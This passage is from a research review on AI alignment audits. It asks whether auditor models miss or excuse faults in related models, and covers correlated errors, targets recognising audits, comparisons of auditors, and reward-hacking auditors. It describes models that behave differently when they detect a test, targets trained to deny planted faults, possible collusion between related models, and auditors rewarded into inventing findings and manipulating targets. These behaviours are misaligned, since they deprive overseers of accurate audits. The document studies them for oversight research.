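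The complaint study gives a small hint that models may be more generous to related models. GPT-5 played the customer in the main experiment, and Ng and colleagues repeated some conversations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer. When GPT-5 was the service agent, it offered an average of $52.90 in goodwill payments to customers played by GPT-5 and $36.00 to those played by DeepSeek. Changing the customer moved the other six agents' offers by about $4 or less. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain GPT-5's difference, because five runs with GPT-5 in both roles all gave averages between $49 and $55.

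This could be specific to GPT-5, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered its own copies almost the same amount as it offered GPT-5 customers. GPT-5's conversations with itself were also longer, at 10.8 turns instead of 9.1, which left more time to make concessions. The setting also differs from an audit, because a customer wants compensation while an auditor looks for faults. Still, GPT-5 behaved very differently when talking to a copy of itself, while the judge's score for its handling of the complaints barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.59 out of 5. An audit could also go differently because the auditor and target are related, and a judge's scores might not show it.

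## Do models of one family miss the same things?

Models from one family tend to make the same mistakes, but models from different developers share many mistakes too, especially the most accurate models. Most of the evidence comes from models that answered exam questions or judged finished text. None of these experiments measured how often two auditors missed the same fault after talking to a target model.

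### An impartial auditor can share the target's mistake

An auditor that shares a blind spot with its target misses faults that a lenient judge would notice but score too gently. It misses them because both models are wrong in the same way about what is normal, harmful or worth testing. If the bakery's bookkeeper and its auditor both judge that a weekly summary needn't mention a duplicate payment, the auditor can be impartial and still clear the bookkeeper. Hiding the target's identity or telling the auditor to be strict might reduce leniency, but it wouldn't correct the shared mistake.

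Such a belief can affect every stage of an audit. An auditor that associates concealment with large sums may test only scenarios with large sums, and never a flour bill. When it reads the replies, it may accept "all invoices are settled" as a full answer because it would have answered the same way. In its report, it may list the duplicate as a bookkeeping slip, so the people deciding whether to release the model have no reason to ask about honesty.

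A shared mistake can look like favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's exam answers to mark the answers of others. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so the marks overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the judge's own developer. Using an answer key would have corrected these marks, but telling the judge to be fair couldn't have.

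Real audits rarely have an answer key, so shared blind spots are hard to identify. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment hadn't caught. A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could a target that behaves better when it recognises a test, which was METR's stated worry.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

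Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On the HELM leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The 71 models matched 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had more options, models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

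Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared trait added to this agreement. On HELM, having the same developer added 2.2 percentage points, while making both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. Family mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where having the same developer added 6.6 points, having the same base architecture added another 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.0. One reason accurate models err alike may be that they fail mainly on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option.

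Models from different developers may also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An evaluator could therefore choose an auditor from another company without knowing that it is closely related to the target.

For an audit, whether two models fail on the same items matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. Researchers measure this with an error correlation, which is 1 if two models fail on exactly the same items and 0 if one model's failures don't help to predict the other's. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, using 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The correlation averaged 0.39 across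 all pairs of models. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.44, barely more than the 0.39 for pairs from different families.

The three pairs of models with the most correlated errors each combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

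Kohli's result is weak evidence that family hardly matters, because the panel had only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the difference between same-family and other pairs was larger, at 0.11. The study also treated the human majority's answer as correct even on ambiguous sentences, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings.

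Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were combinations of models and prompts, so some same-family pairs may have been one model with two prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges and found a family difference of 0.19 on one dataset, but concluded that family alone didn't explain the shared errors. Even two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed didn't fail on all the same items. Their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24.

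Models from different developers can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five such models, used as judges, with human raters on everyday questions in Indian languages. When they rated whether an answer's language was acceptable, the judges agreed with each other as closely as people did (a correlation of 0.36 in both cases), but their correlation with people was only 0.21. When they rated whether an answer met checkable requirements, their correlation with people rose to 0.42, close to the 0.47 among people.

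Deciding whether a bookkeeper meant to conceal a payment is closer to the first kind of judgment. If a Claude auditor and a Gemini auditor both clear the bookkeeper, they may be right, or they may share a mistaken view of a bookkeeper's duties to an employer.

### What a second auditor adds

Suppose that two auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. More generally, if each auditor misses a share *p* of faults and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

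*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, both auditors miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of the faults, three times the 4% they would both miss if they were independent. With a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second auditor catches nothing that the first misses.

If auditors err like judges, the measured correlations suggest how much pairing auditors from different families might help. With *SynthAVE*'s figures, two auditors from the same family would both miss 12.5% of faults, and two from different families would both miss 9.4%. With Kohli's figures for sentences, the joint miss rate would fall only from 11.0% to 10.2%. Even with different families, both rates are well above the 4% expected if the auditors erred independently.

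For larger groups, survey statisticians have a formula that converts *n* correlated opinions into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five auditors with a correlation *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent auditors. Adding more auditors with the same correlation can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is two in this case.

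| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models provided about two effective votes. In *RoPoLL* (2026), which drew on a pool of 13 judges, the gains from a larger panel levelled off at about three judges.

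Taking one judge from every family doesn't guarantee more independence. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In the 32-judge study, replacing some of the six most accurate models with models ranked between 15th and 32nd improved both the accuracy and the effective size of the panels. A somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes may therefore provide a better second opinion than the second-best model.

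The effective number describes the reliability of the average of several verdicts, but a developer that investigates whenever any auditor raises a concern needs to know how often every auditor misses the fault. If all the auditors are blind to the same 10% of faults and independently miss 11% of the rest, each misses 20% overall. The misses of any two auditors then have a correlation of 0.44, and 11% of faults get past both. Adding auditors with the same blind spot lowers the joint miss rate towards 10%, but never below it.

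Auditors may share fewer errors than these judges did. Every judge in a panel gets the same items, while auditors choose their own questions and can end up in very different conversations. Slater and colleagues found that auditors running GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 disagreed sharply about how often DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with harmful requests. The experiment had no known fault to check the auditors' findings against, so it can't show which auditor missed something.

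### Can a target recognise a relative's writing?

Using an auditor from the target's own model family could also weaken an audit by making it easier for the target to detect. The auditor writes nearly everything the target reads, so a target that recognises its own family's writing might conclude that no real user is present and behave as if it were being tested.

Models respond differently to their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain a model was about the next word as it read different texts. Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading answers from four other models. This was true even when the answers appeared as a user's message, which is how a target sees an auditor's words. The effect grew with model size and was essentially absent in the smallest models.

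But the four other models all came from other families, so the experiment shows only that a model responds differently to its own text. It didn't test text from other models in the same family. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment did predict such text more easily, which suggests that belonging to the same family can have a similar effect. Neither experiment checked whether the model reading the text then behaved as if someone were testing it.

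Naming the model that wrote a text is much harder. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models texts written by all ten and asked which model had written each one. The models were right about 10–11% of the time, when guessing would have given 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Any sign that the user is an AI might also be enough to make a target suspect a test, even if it can't tell which model is writing.

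Anthropic tested this more general ability in its card for Mythos Preview. A model rewrote the user's messages in transcripts of real coding sessions, using summaries of what the user had said and was like. A judge then had to tell the real sessions from the imitations. More capable models were better at this, and their ability to spot imitations was improving faster than their ability to write convincing ones. Mythos Preview imitated people by using long file paths, natural typos and unexplained commands. Haiku 4.5 mistook many of these habits for signs of AI writing.

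The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the same model always wrote the imitations and judged them. Mythos Preview may have been good at recognising its own style or at recognising AI writing in general. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would have had to show it imitations by models from other families as well.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied whole Petri audits by showing a judge one audit and one real session and asking which was more realistic. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge chose the audit, and it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell the two apart. In audits that tested whether the target would cheat on impossible coding tasks, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The judge was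 also much less likely to call these audits "too clean".

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge in the main experiment. Kissane and colleagues also tried DeepSeek V3.2 as a target and as a judge. The two judges differed greatly in how well they spotted audits, while changing the target made little difference. Because the auditor was always a Claude model, the difference between the judges could come from skill or from whether the judge belonged to the auditor's family. Telling these explanations apart would require auditors from at least two families, with judges from both families reading the audits of each.

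A later study suggests that family matters less than other differences between models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and asked each target model to pick out the audits. If models were better at recognizing audits run by a model of their own family, the Claude models should have been the hardest to fool.

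| Model trying to spot the audits | Share of comparisons in which it chose the audit as more realistic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% |

GPT-5.5, from another developer, mistook audits for real sessions least often. Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake ten times as often as GPT-5.5 when reading audits written by another copy of itself. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, the rate ranged from 66% for Haiku 4.5 to 3% for Opus 4.7 itself. Capability probably explains much of that range within one family, although Opus 4.7 was also reading its own writing. A family effect could still exist alongside these differences, since Ahlqvist and colleagues didn't run the same test with an auditor from another family.

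A family's style would be most visible in its wording, but wording may not be how models recognize most audits. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a tool that made an auditor's first message more realistic but didn't improve the audit as a whole. The auditor's skill matters too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a Haiku 4.5 auditor to investigate better, and its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 even though the training didn't reward realism separately.

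The realism win rate is also an imprecise measure. Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* found that Sonnet 4.5 chose the audit 30 to 43 points more often when the audit came second in the pair, and Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. Spotting an audit when asked to look for one is also different from suspecting one unprompted. GPT-5.5 was the best at spotting audits but rarely mentioned a test when it was the target.

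Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what the target does, either. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in Kissane and colleagues' realistic audits as in the ordinary ones. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5. But those audits also left out the blunt provocations that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action, so the fall doesn't show that it had acted that way because it recognised a test.

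### Does a relative know where to look?

The argument for using a related auditor is that two models with the same training may struggle in the same situations, so the auditor could check the target for faults it has itself. This could work for faults a model can recognise but can't reliably avoid, such as claiming to have finished a long task when some of it remains. It wouldn't work for behaviour the model doesn't recognise as a fault.

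Ahlqvist and colleagues provide some support for this argument. In their method, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. This raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The copy may have helped because it knew what would make the target suspicious, but any capable critic might have helped. Showing that it matters whether the critic is related to the target would require a comparison in which an unrelated critic improves realism less.

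The method also gave the target's copy some control over the audit. Only 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the purpose of the scenario, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and the audits of GPT-5.5 moved away from what they were supposed to test. In a small follow-up, the audits stayed closer to their purpose when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic. Ahlqvist and colleagues warn that a target's copy could collude with the target, but they saw no sign of it. Apparently, an audit can move away from its purpose even without collusion if the critic considers only realism.

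Models' descriptions of themselves provide evidence against the idea that an auditor has inside knowledge of related models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models say about their own behaviour with predictions based on how other models behave, and concluded that the self-descriptions are generic. More capable models weren't better at describing themselves. If a model has little special insight into its own behaviour, it probably has even less into a related model's. An auditor could still find a related model's weak spots, without being able to describe them, by inventing situations that it would handle badly itself.

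An unrelated auditor might make up for any lack of inside knowledge by reading transcripts of the target's earlier runs, but this hasn't worked well so far. Although scores rose when auditors had the transcripts, Slater and colleagues concluded that the auditors couldn't use them to tailor their audits to that target. The researchers suggest that presenting the transcripts in other ways might work better.

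## Does changing the auditor change the findings?

Changing the auditor can change the findings a great deal. In one experiment, replacing one auditor with another moved the average misbehaviour score by about three points on a ten-point scale, even though the target, instructions and judges stayed the same. No published experiment has yet shown how much of such a difference comes from capture, because auditors also differ in ability, temperament and how they talk.

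### Why two auditors might disagree

Suppose two auditors test the bakery's bookkeeper, and one reports that the bookkeeper concealed the duplicate payment while the other reports nothing. The second auditor may have lacked skill, and perhaps supplied a ledger so muddled that the bookkeeper couldn't have noticed the duplicate.

The auditor may have been unwilling to probe. Some models refuse to write a scenario that involves fraud, some accept the first polite answer, and some notice a fault but consider it too minor to report.

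The two auditors may also have asked their questions in different styles. A bookkeeper will answer a friendly owner differently from an accusing one, so both reports could accurately describe the auditors' conversations.

Finally, the second auditor may be related to the target and share its excuses or its blind spots.

An auditor that stops pressing after the bookkeeper's explanation may have been persuaded, or it may be a model that never presses any target. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers need to know how the same auditor behaves with other targets to tell them apart.

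### Two auditors and two targets

Slater and colleagues come closest to a proper comparison of auditors that converse with their targets. They used Petri with two auditors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, and chose Grok as a model with fewer guardrails. Each auditor tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, so one of the four pairs was Grok auditing itself.

Each auditor had 60 turns to draw out one of three behaviours from a coding agent: cheating on a task whose checks it couldn't pass honestly (reward hacking), endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from a user (sycophancy), or building something harmful that was presented as ordinary work. Some runs gave the auditor no extra material, while others let it browse a real codebase for inspiration or read transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark. Slater and colleagues planned 20 runs per combination.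 Three judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3), from model families that supplied neither auditors nor targets, scored each run from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged their scores.

| Auditor → target | Reward hacking: no extra material | With codebase | With transcripts | Sycophancy: no extra material | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 → DeepSeek | 1.68 | 1.43 | 4.81 | 5.70 | 4.10 | 7.08 |
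| GPT-5.6 → Grok | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 | 3.35 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Grok → DeepSeek | 3.85 | 1.78 | 7.02 | 7.40 | 6.50 | 7.62 |
| Grok → Grok | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 | 2.35 | 2.80 | 2.40 |

Without extra material, a developer that used only GPT-5.6 would conclude that neither target cheats much, while one that used only Grok would see a moderate problem in both. With the codebase, the gap between the auditors almost disappeared because the scores from Grok's audits fell to the level of GPT-5.6's. The transcripts raised scores for every pair, though most of the rise came from the benchmark's abstract, which was supplied with them. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

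The style of questioning may explain part of the gap in reward hacking. The judges rated the realism of GPT-5.6's audits at 8.3 or above and Grok's at 6.8 or below. The codebase made Grok's audits more realistic, and the targets then cheated less. Slater and colleagues suggest that targets may treat shortcuts as more acceptable in a toy scenario, but they add that a codebase may also restrict the auditor's creativity. The judges agreed only weakly on realism, so the explanation is tentative.

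In the harmful-compliance audits, OpenAI's service flagged requests to GPT-5.6 as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them when the auditor had transcripts or no extra material, but not when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues therefore lost four of their 36 combinations and left GPT-5.6 out of the analysis of harmful compliance. These refusals were easy to notice because the runs were missing. An auditor that ran every session but avoided making the harmful request would have been harder to notice, because it would have produced a complete set of low scores.

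The auditor's lack of skill also produced a low score. In one sycophancy run, Grok wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place. The results still included the run, with the lowest score on the scale, which is the score a perfectly behaved target would get.

### Did Grok go easier on itself?

Slater and colleagues don't estimate a family effect, but their averages let us roughly separate a judge's favouritism from its general strictness. In the sycophancy audits without extra material, Grok drew out 1.70 points more than GPT-5.6 did when the target was DeepSeek, but 1.00 point less when the target was Grok. Relative to GPT-5.6, Grok therefore drew out 2.70 points less from its own copy than from the unrelated model. This gap was 4.60 points with the codebase and 2.81 with transcripts. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a difference this large is unlikely to be due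 to chance.

The reward hacking results show the opposite pattern. Without extra material, Grok drew out 2.17 points more reward hacking than GPT-5.6 did from DeepSeek, and 3.08 points more from Grok itself. The difference between these two gaps is small enough to be noise. If Grok had a general tendency to go easy on itself, it should appear in both behaviours.

Something other than kinship could still explain the sycophancy result. Grok's way of applying pressure may work well on DeepSeek and badly on Grok, as might be true of any two models. Telling a family effect from a quirk of one pair would take at least one more related pair, such as GPT-5.6 auditing itself, but the researchers left GPT-5.6 out as a target because they expected high costs and many refusals. The targets also had no known fault, so a higher score shows that an auditor provoked more misbehaviour, but not that it described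 the target more accurately.

Slater and colleagues advise researchers to pilot a Petri study with several auditors. This would show how much the results depend on the choice of auditor, although it wouldn't show which auditor to believe.

Swapping the auditor doesn't always matter. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, compared Google's small Gemma 4 model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditors and found them interchangeable. But their method also steers the target's word choices towards the bad behaviour, and in its main test it raised the average score for that behaviour from 51% to 100%. With scores that high, a better auditor has little room to improve the result.

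### When lack of skill looks like capture

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built their 56 targets with known faults from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, by training some targets on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They used two further methods to train the targets not to confess. This was necessary because, they report, the targets trained on documents had confessed on about 51% of test prompts.

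The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an additional tool. It investigated each target 16 times per configuration and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. But tools that revealed useful evidence when researchers tested them separately often failed to help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

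Auditors neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had a simpler version of the text-completion tool, which required them to write the openings themselves, they never used it.

Auditors followed false leads in one configuration, which gave them summaries of earlier Petri audits of the same target. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as auditors without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They spotted a target that deferred to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but spotted one that withheld information to protect animals less often (37 of 64, down from 60).

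Auditors also misread evidence they had. One target became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

The simplest explanation in that case is that the auditor failed to form the right hypothesis. Someone who saw only the summaries and the final report might well suspect capture, since the auditor had the evidence and described something else. But the evidence came from a judge's summary, so the target had not argued the auditor out of anything. Kinship between the models is also an unlikely cause, because the auditor was a Claude model and the target a Llama model.

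The results with another tool, honesty steering, are harder to interpret. It alters a target's internal activity to make it more truthful, but the steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and auditors with this tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time. This resembles capture because the target's words made the auditor less accurate. But a reader who hadn't taken part in the conversation would probably have believed the same confessions, so the problem is better described as bad evidence.

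Capture may still have contributed to the failures in *AuditBench*. In every audit, the auditor talked to a target that had learned to deny its fault, and it may sometimes have believed the denials. Sheshadri and colleagues used only one auditor and didn't give its records to readers who hadn't taken part in the audits, so they can't say how often this happened. They didn't measure false alarms either, because the auditor wasn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right.

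The targets were also more closely related to their auditor, Haiku 4.5, than their names suggest, because Claude models wrote the conversations and documents used to train the faults into them. If related models share blind spots because they share training text, Haiku 4.5 may have had a little in common with all 56 targets.

### Two hints of a family effect

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each one with a new target for up to three exchanges. They tested whether the target would exceed its instructions in three situations: the user only asked questions, a colleague's password was in a nearby file, or a file the target needed to edit was locked. With three targets, this made 900 audits. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the auditor and every judge, and the larger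 DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the targets.

Lim and Neo warn that this shared family may have affected DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. They cite a small difference in realism. When the user only asked questions, the judge took the audits of DeepSeek V4 Pro for real sessions 5.5 percentage points less often than it did the genuine sessions that the audits continued. For every other combination of target and situation, the difference was within two standard errors of zero.

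This is a weak hint, because one exception of that size among nine combinations could easily be chance. It also disappeared when Lim and Neo checked it by cutting the audits and the original sessions to the same length. The audits in that combination then scored 3 points higher than the originals.

The warning is still sensible, because the experiment couldn't have detected favouritism in the findings. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's password more often than the other two targets, but no target used it in more than 6 of 100 audits. A second auditor might have found more cases. Lim and Neo noticed that in some audits the target never ran a command that would have revealed the password, so the target had no opportunity to misuse it. The low rates may therefore be due as much to the auditor's restraint as to the targets' caution.

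The second hint comes from *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. To find a cheap auditor for these biases, they tested five open-weight models on three targets, one for each bias, and compared the results with GPT-5's. Another model scored each auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

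Gemma 4 31B came closest to GPT-5, with a mean squared difference of 0.156. Llama 3.3 70B, the only candidate from the same model family as the targets, came last with 3.630, or a typical gap of about 1.9 points. It received the same score on all three targets, as would an auditor that never found anything.

Llama 3.3 70B may have come last because it shares a blind spot with the model it audited, or because it is a less capable auditor. It dates from 2024 and was much older than the Gemma and Qwen auditors. Testing all five auditors on a Gemma or Qwen model with the same biases would help show which explanation is right. If Llama 3.3 70B still came last, lower capability would be the more likely explanation.

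Wang, Bau and Wallace calibrated by choosing the auditor whose scores were most like GPT-5's. This is a flaw for anyone who wants to copy the method, because an auditor that found more than GPT-5 would have looked worse. In the basic condition, their chosen auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, although its instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them. It stopped early with many targets, a habit that an observer could mistake for persuasion.

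### A high bar for reporting can look like favouritism

A comparison of models that only read code shows how easily an auditor's reporting habits can be mistaken for loyalty. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short programs and used hidden tests to identify the faulty ones. An OpenAI model and a stronger Claude model then each read every program eight times. A program counted as caught if, in any reading, the model reported a problem serious enough to block it.

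The Claude model blocked fewer programs than the OpenAI model, whether they were faulty (3.6% compared with 30.0%) or correct (3.3% compared with 16.0%). Its lower catch rate may therefore not reflect favouritism towards a related model's work. When Dong counted every problem the models mentioned, including those they marked as advisory, the Claude model caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and the OpenAI model caught 34.5%.

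The Claude model noticed more but blocked less. It may set a high bar for blocking anyone's code, or it may have rated its findings as less severe because the code seemed familiar. Dong can't distinguish these explanations because Claude wrote all the code. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, which affects how much eight readings add to a single reading.

The table shows what each experiment had available for telling the explanations apart.

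| Experiment | Auditors compared | Known faults | Clean controls | Related pairs | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slater and colleagues | 2 | No | No | Grok with itself | Outright refusal from low scores |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 1 | Yes | No | None | Missing evidence from failure to use it |
| Lim and Neo | 1 | No | No | 1 of 3 targets | Differences between targets under one auditor |
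| Wang, Bau and Wallace | 5, plus GPT-5 | Yes | No | 1 of 5 auditors | Successful auditors from unsuccessful ones |
| Dong (readers only) | Several | Yes | Yes | Claude reading Claude | Noticing a fault from deciding to block it |

### An experiment that could isolate capture

To isolate capture, researchers would need several model families that serve as both auditors and targets. Each family would supply targets with planted faults and clean twins that had gone through similar training without the fault. Every auditor would test every target without knowing which it had. For the faulty targets, the researchers could then fit a model like this:

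log-odds(fault found) = (auditor effect) + (target effect) + *k* × (same family)

The auditor effect covers general skill, willingness and style, and the target effect covers how well the fault is hidden. If *k* is negative, auditors find fewer faults in related models than their overall records predict. Each family has a related pair, so a quirk of one pair, such as Grok's trouble with its own copy, would affect the result less.

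Testing an auditor on clean twins, which lack the hidden quirk, shows whether it finds more faults because it is perceptive or because it accuses every model. It also reveals flaws in the set-up. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 read answers from models with and without a hidden quirk. When the models' instructions forbade them to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a clean model had no quirk. If the test had included only models with quirks, the auditor would have seemed good at detecting them.

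A clean twin is hard to make because training can introduce unplanned faults. A mistake in the training data made some of the first *AuditBench* targets write imaginary user replies, and the researchers had to retrain them. An auditor that correctly reported this fault would have been marked wrong under the answer key. Dong found a similar problem in later tests on scientific results and data, where some of the auditor's apparent false alarms were real defects in supposedly clean items. People therefore need to check the alarms on clean targets before counting them as errors. The models that write the training material should also come from more than one family, or every target will be partly related to the same auditor.

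The regression would measure kinship but not persuasion or drift. To measure those, the researchers would run the fresh-reader test on every finished record, using new copies of the auditor model. If the auditors identified 50% of the planted faults and the fresh readers identified 60% from the same records, taking part in the conversation would have lowered the auditors' detection rate by 10 percentage points.

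Some of that loss could come from an auditor sticking to its own early guesses. To measure how much comes from the target, the researchers could remove the target's explanations from a random half of the audits before the auditor saw them, leaving the target's actions and factual answers. If the loss shrank from 10 points to 3 in those audits, the explanations would account for most of it. Readers from other model families could then look for evidence that the auditor and its copies had all missed.

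A separate comparison should test the effect of questioning style by having every auditor open with the same scripted messages in some runs and choose its own words in others. If the auditors' findings differ only when they choose their own words, the difference came from how they asked. Any difference that remains under the script probably came from how they followed up or interpreted the answers.

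The basic experiment would be small enough to run. Three families with 14 faulty targets and 14 clean twins each would supply 84 targets. If three auditors each tested every target 16 times, the experiment would take 4,032 audits. Anthropic ran about as many on each model in its assessment of Mythos 5.1, and *AuditBench* reports more than 11,000 investigations.

Most of what is needed to test this already exists. Sheshadri and colleagues have released versions of their targets built on Qwen as well as Llama, so the same 14 behaviours are available in two model families. Slater and colleagues had a second set of graders rescore some of their audits. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) used Claude Fable 5 as its analyst, and fresh copies of the same model disproved one of the analyst's central claims. The researchers worried that those copies shared the analyst's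 assumptions, so they repeated two analyses with GLM-5.2, which is from another family. The models used in all these rechecks were reading existing records.

Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic also combined planted faults with clean controls in audits that involved conversation. They mixed three saboteurs with two harmless models, but all five were Claude models, and the experiment did not compare auditors from different families. None of these studies combines crossed families, planted faults, clean twins and fresh readers.

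Outside researchers could build the whole experiment from open-weight models such as Gemma and Qwen, whose recent versions came close to GPT-5 in the medical calibration. The results might not hold for the strongest closed models. To include those, developers would have to let a competitor's auditor test models with deliberately planted faults, which seems easier to agree to than giving it access to an unreleased product.

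## Can auditors be trained to resist targets without inventing findings?

Training can make an auditor more skilled without teaching it to invent faults, if some of its practice targets have nothing to hide. The main evidence comes from Rosu and Wang, whose auditors talked with their targets. In their summary, Rosu and Wang don't report whether the training also made the auditors harder to persuade.

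### Practice targets with planted faults

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train an auditor this way, researchers need many targets and a way to score each investigation.

Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They planted a fault in a target by describing it in the target's system prompt, so they knew what the auditor should find. In the bakery, for example, they might instruct the bookkeeper never to volunteer its own mistakes. This takes much less work than training a fault into a model, for which Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents per behaviour.

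Earlier work trained simpler investigators. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes models that learned to write a single message to draw out a chosen behaviour, such as a hallucination. The paper warns that using a language model to check the results could lead to reward hacking, which happened with the first two rewards that Rosu and Wang tried.

### Two rewards that backfired

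The first reward was a score, adapted from Petri, for how concerning the transcript looked. The targets were ordinary production models with no planted fault. An auditor can raise this score by bringing out bad behaviour, which is its job, but also by making innocent behaviour look bad, because it writes most of the context. In the bakery, for example, it could invent a ledger entry that makes an honest bookkeeper look like a thief.

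Concern scores don't reliably show which models are saboteurs, even when the auditor hasn't been trained to raise them. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, average scores didn't separate two of the three saboteurs from the two harmless models. One of the harmless models had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. An auditor trained on those scores would have received about as much reward for auditing the harmless models as for auditing those two saboteurs.

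The second reward was a yes or no on whether the auditor had found a planted behaviour. That question has a right answer, but the reward gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful investigation. An auditor might get one vague reply from the bookkeeper, report that the bookkeeper conceals its mistakes, and happen to be right.

The auditors trained on these two rewards learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. The one trained on the concern score often pressed targets for confessions or failed to audit them properly. The one trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

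### Why a confession proves so little

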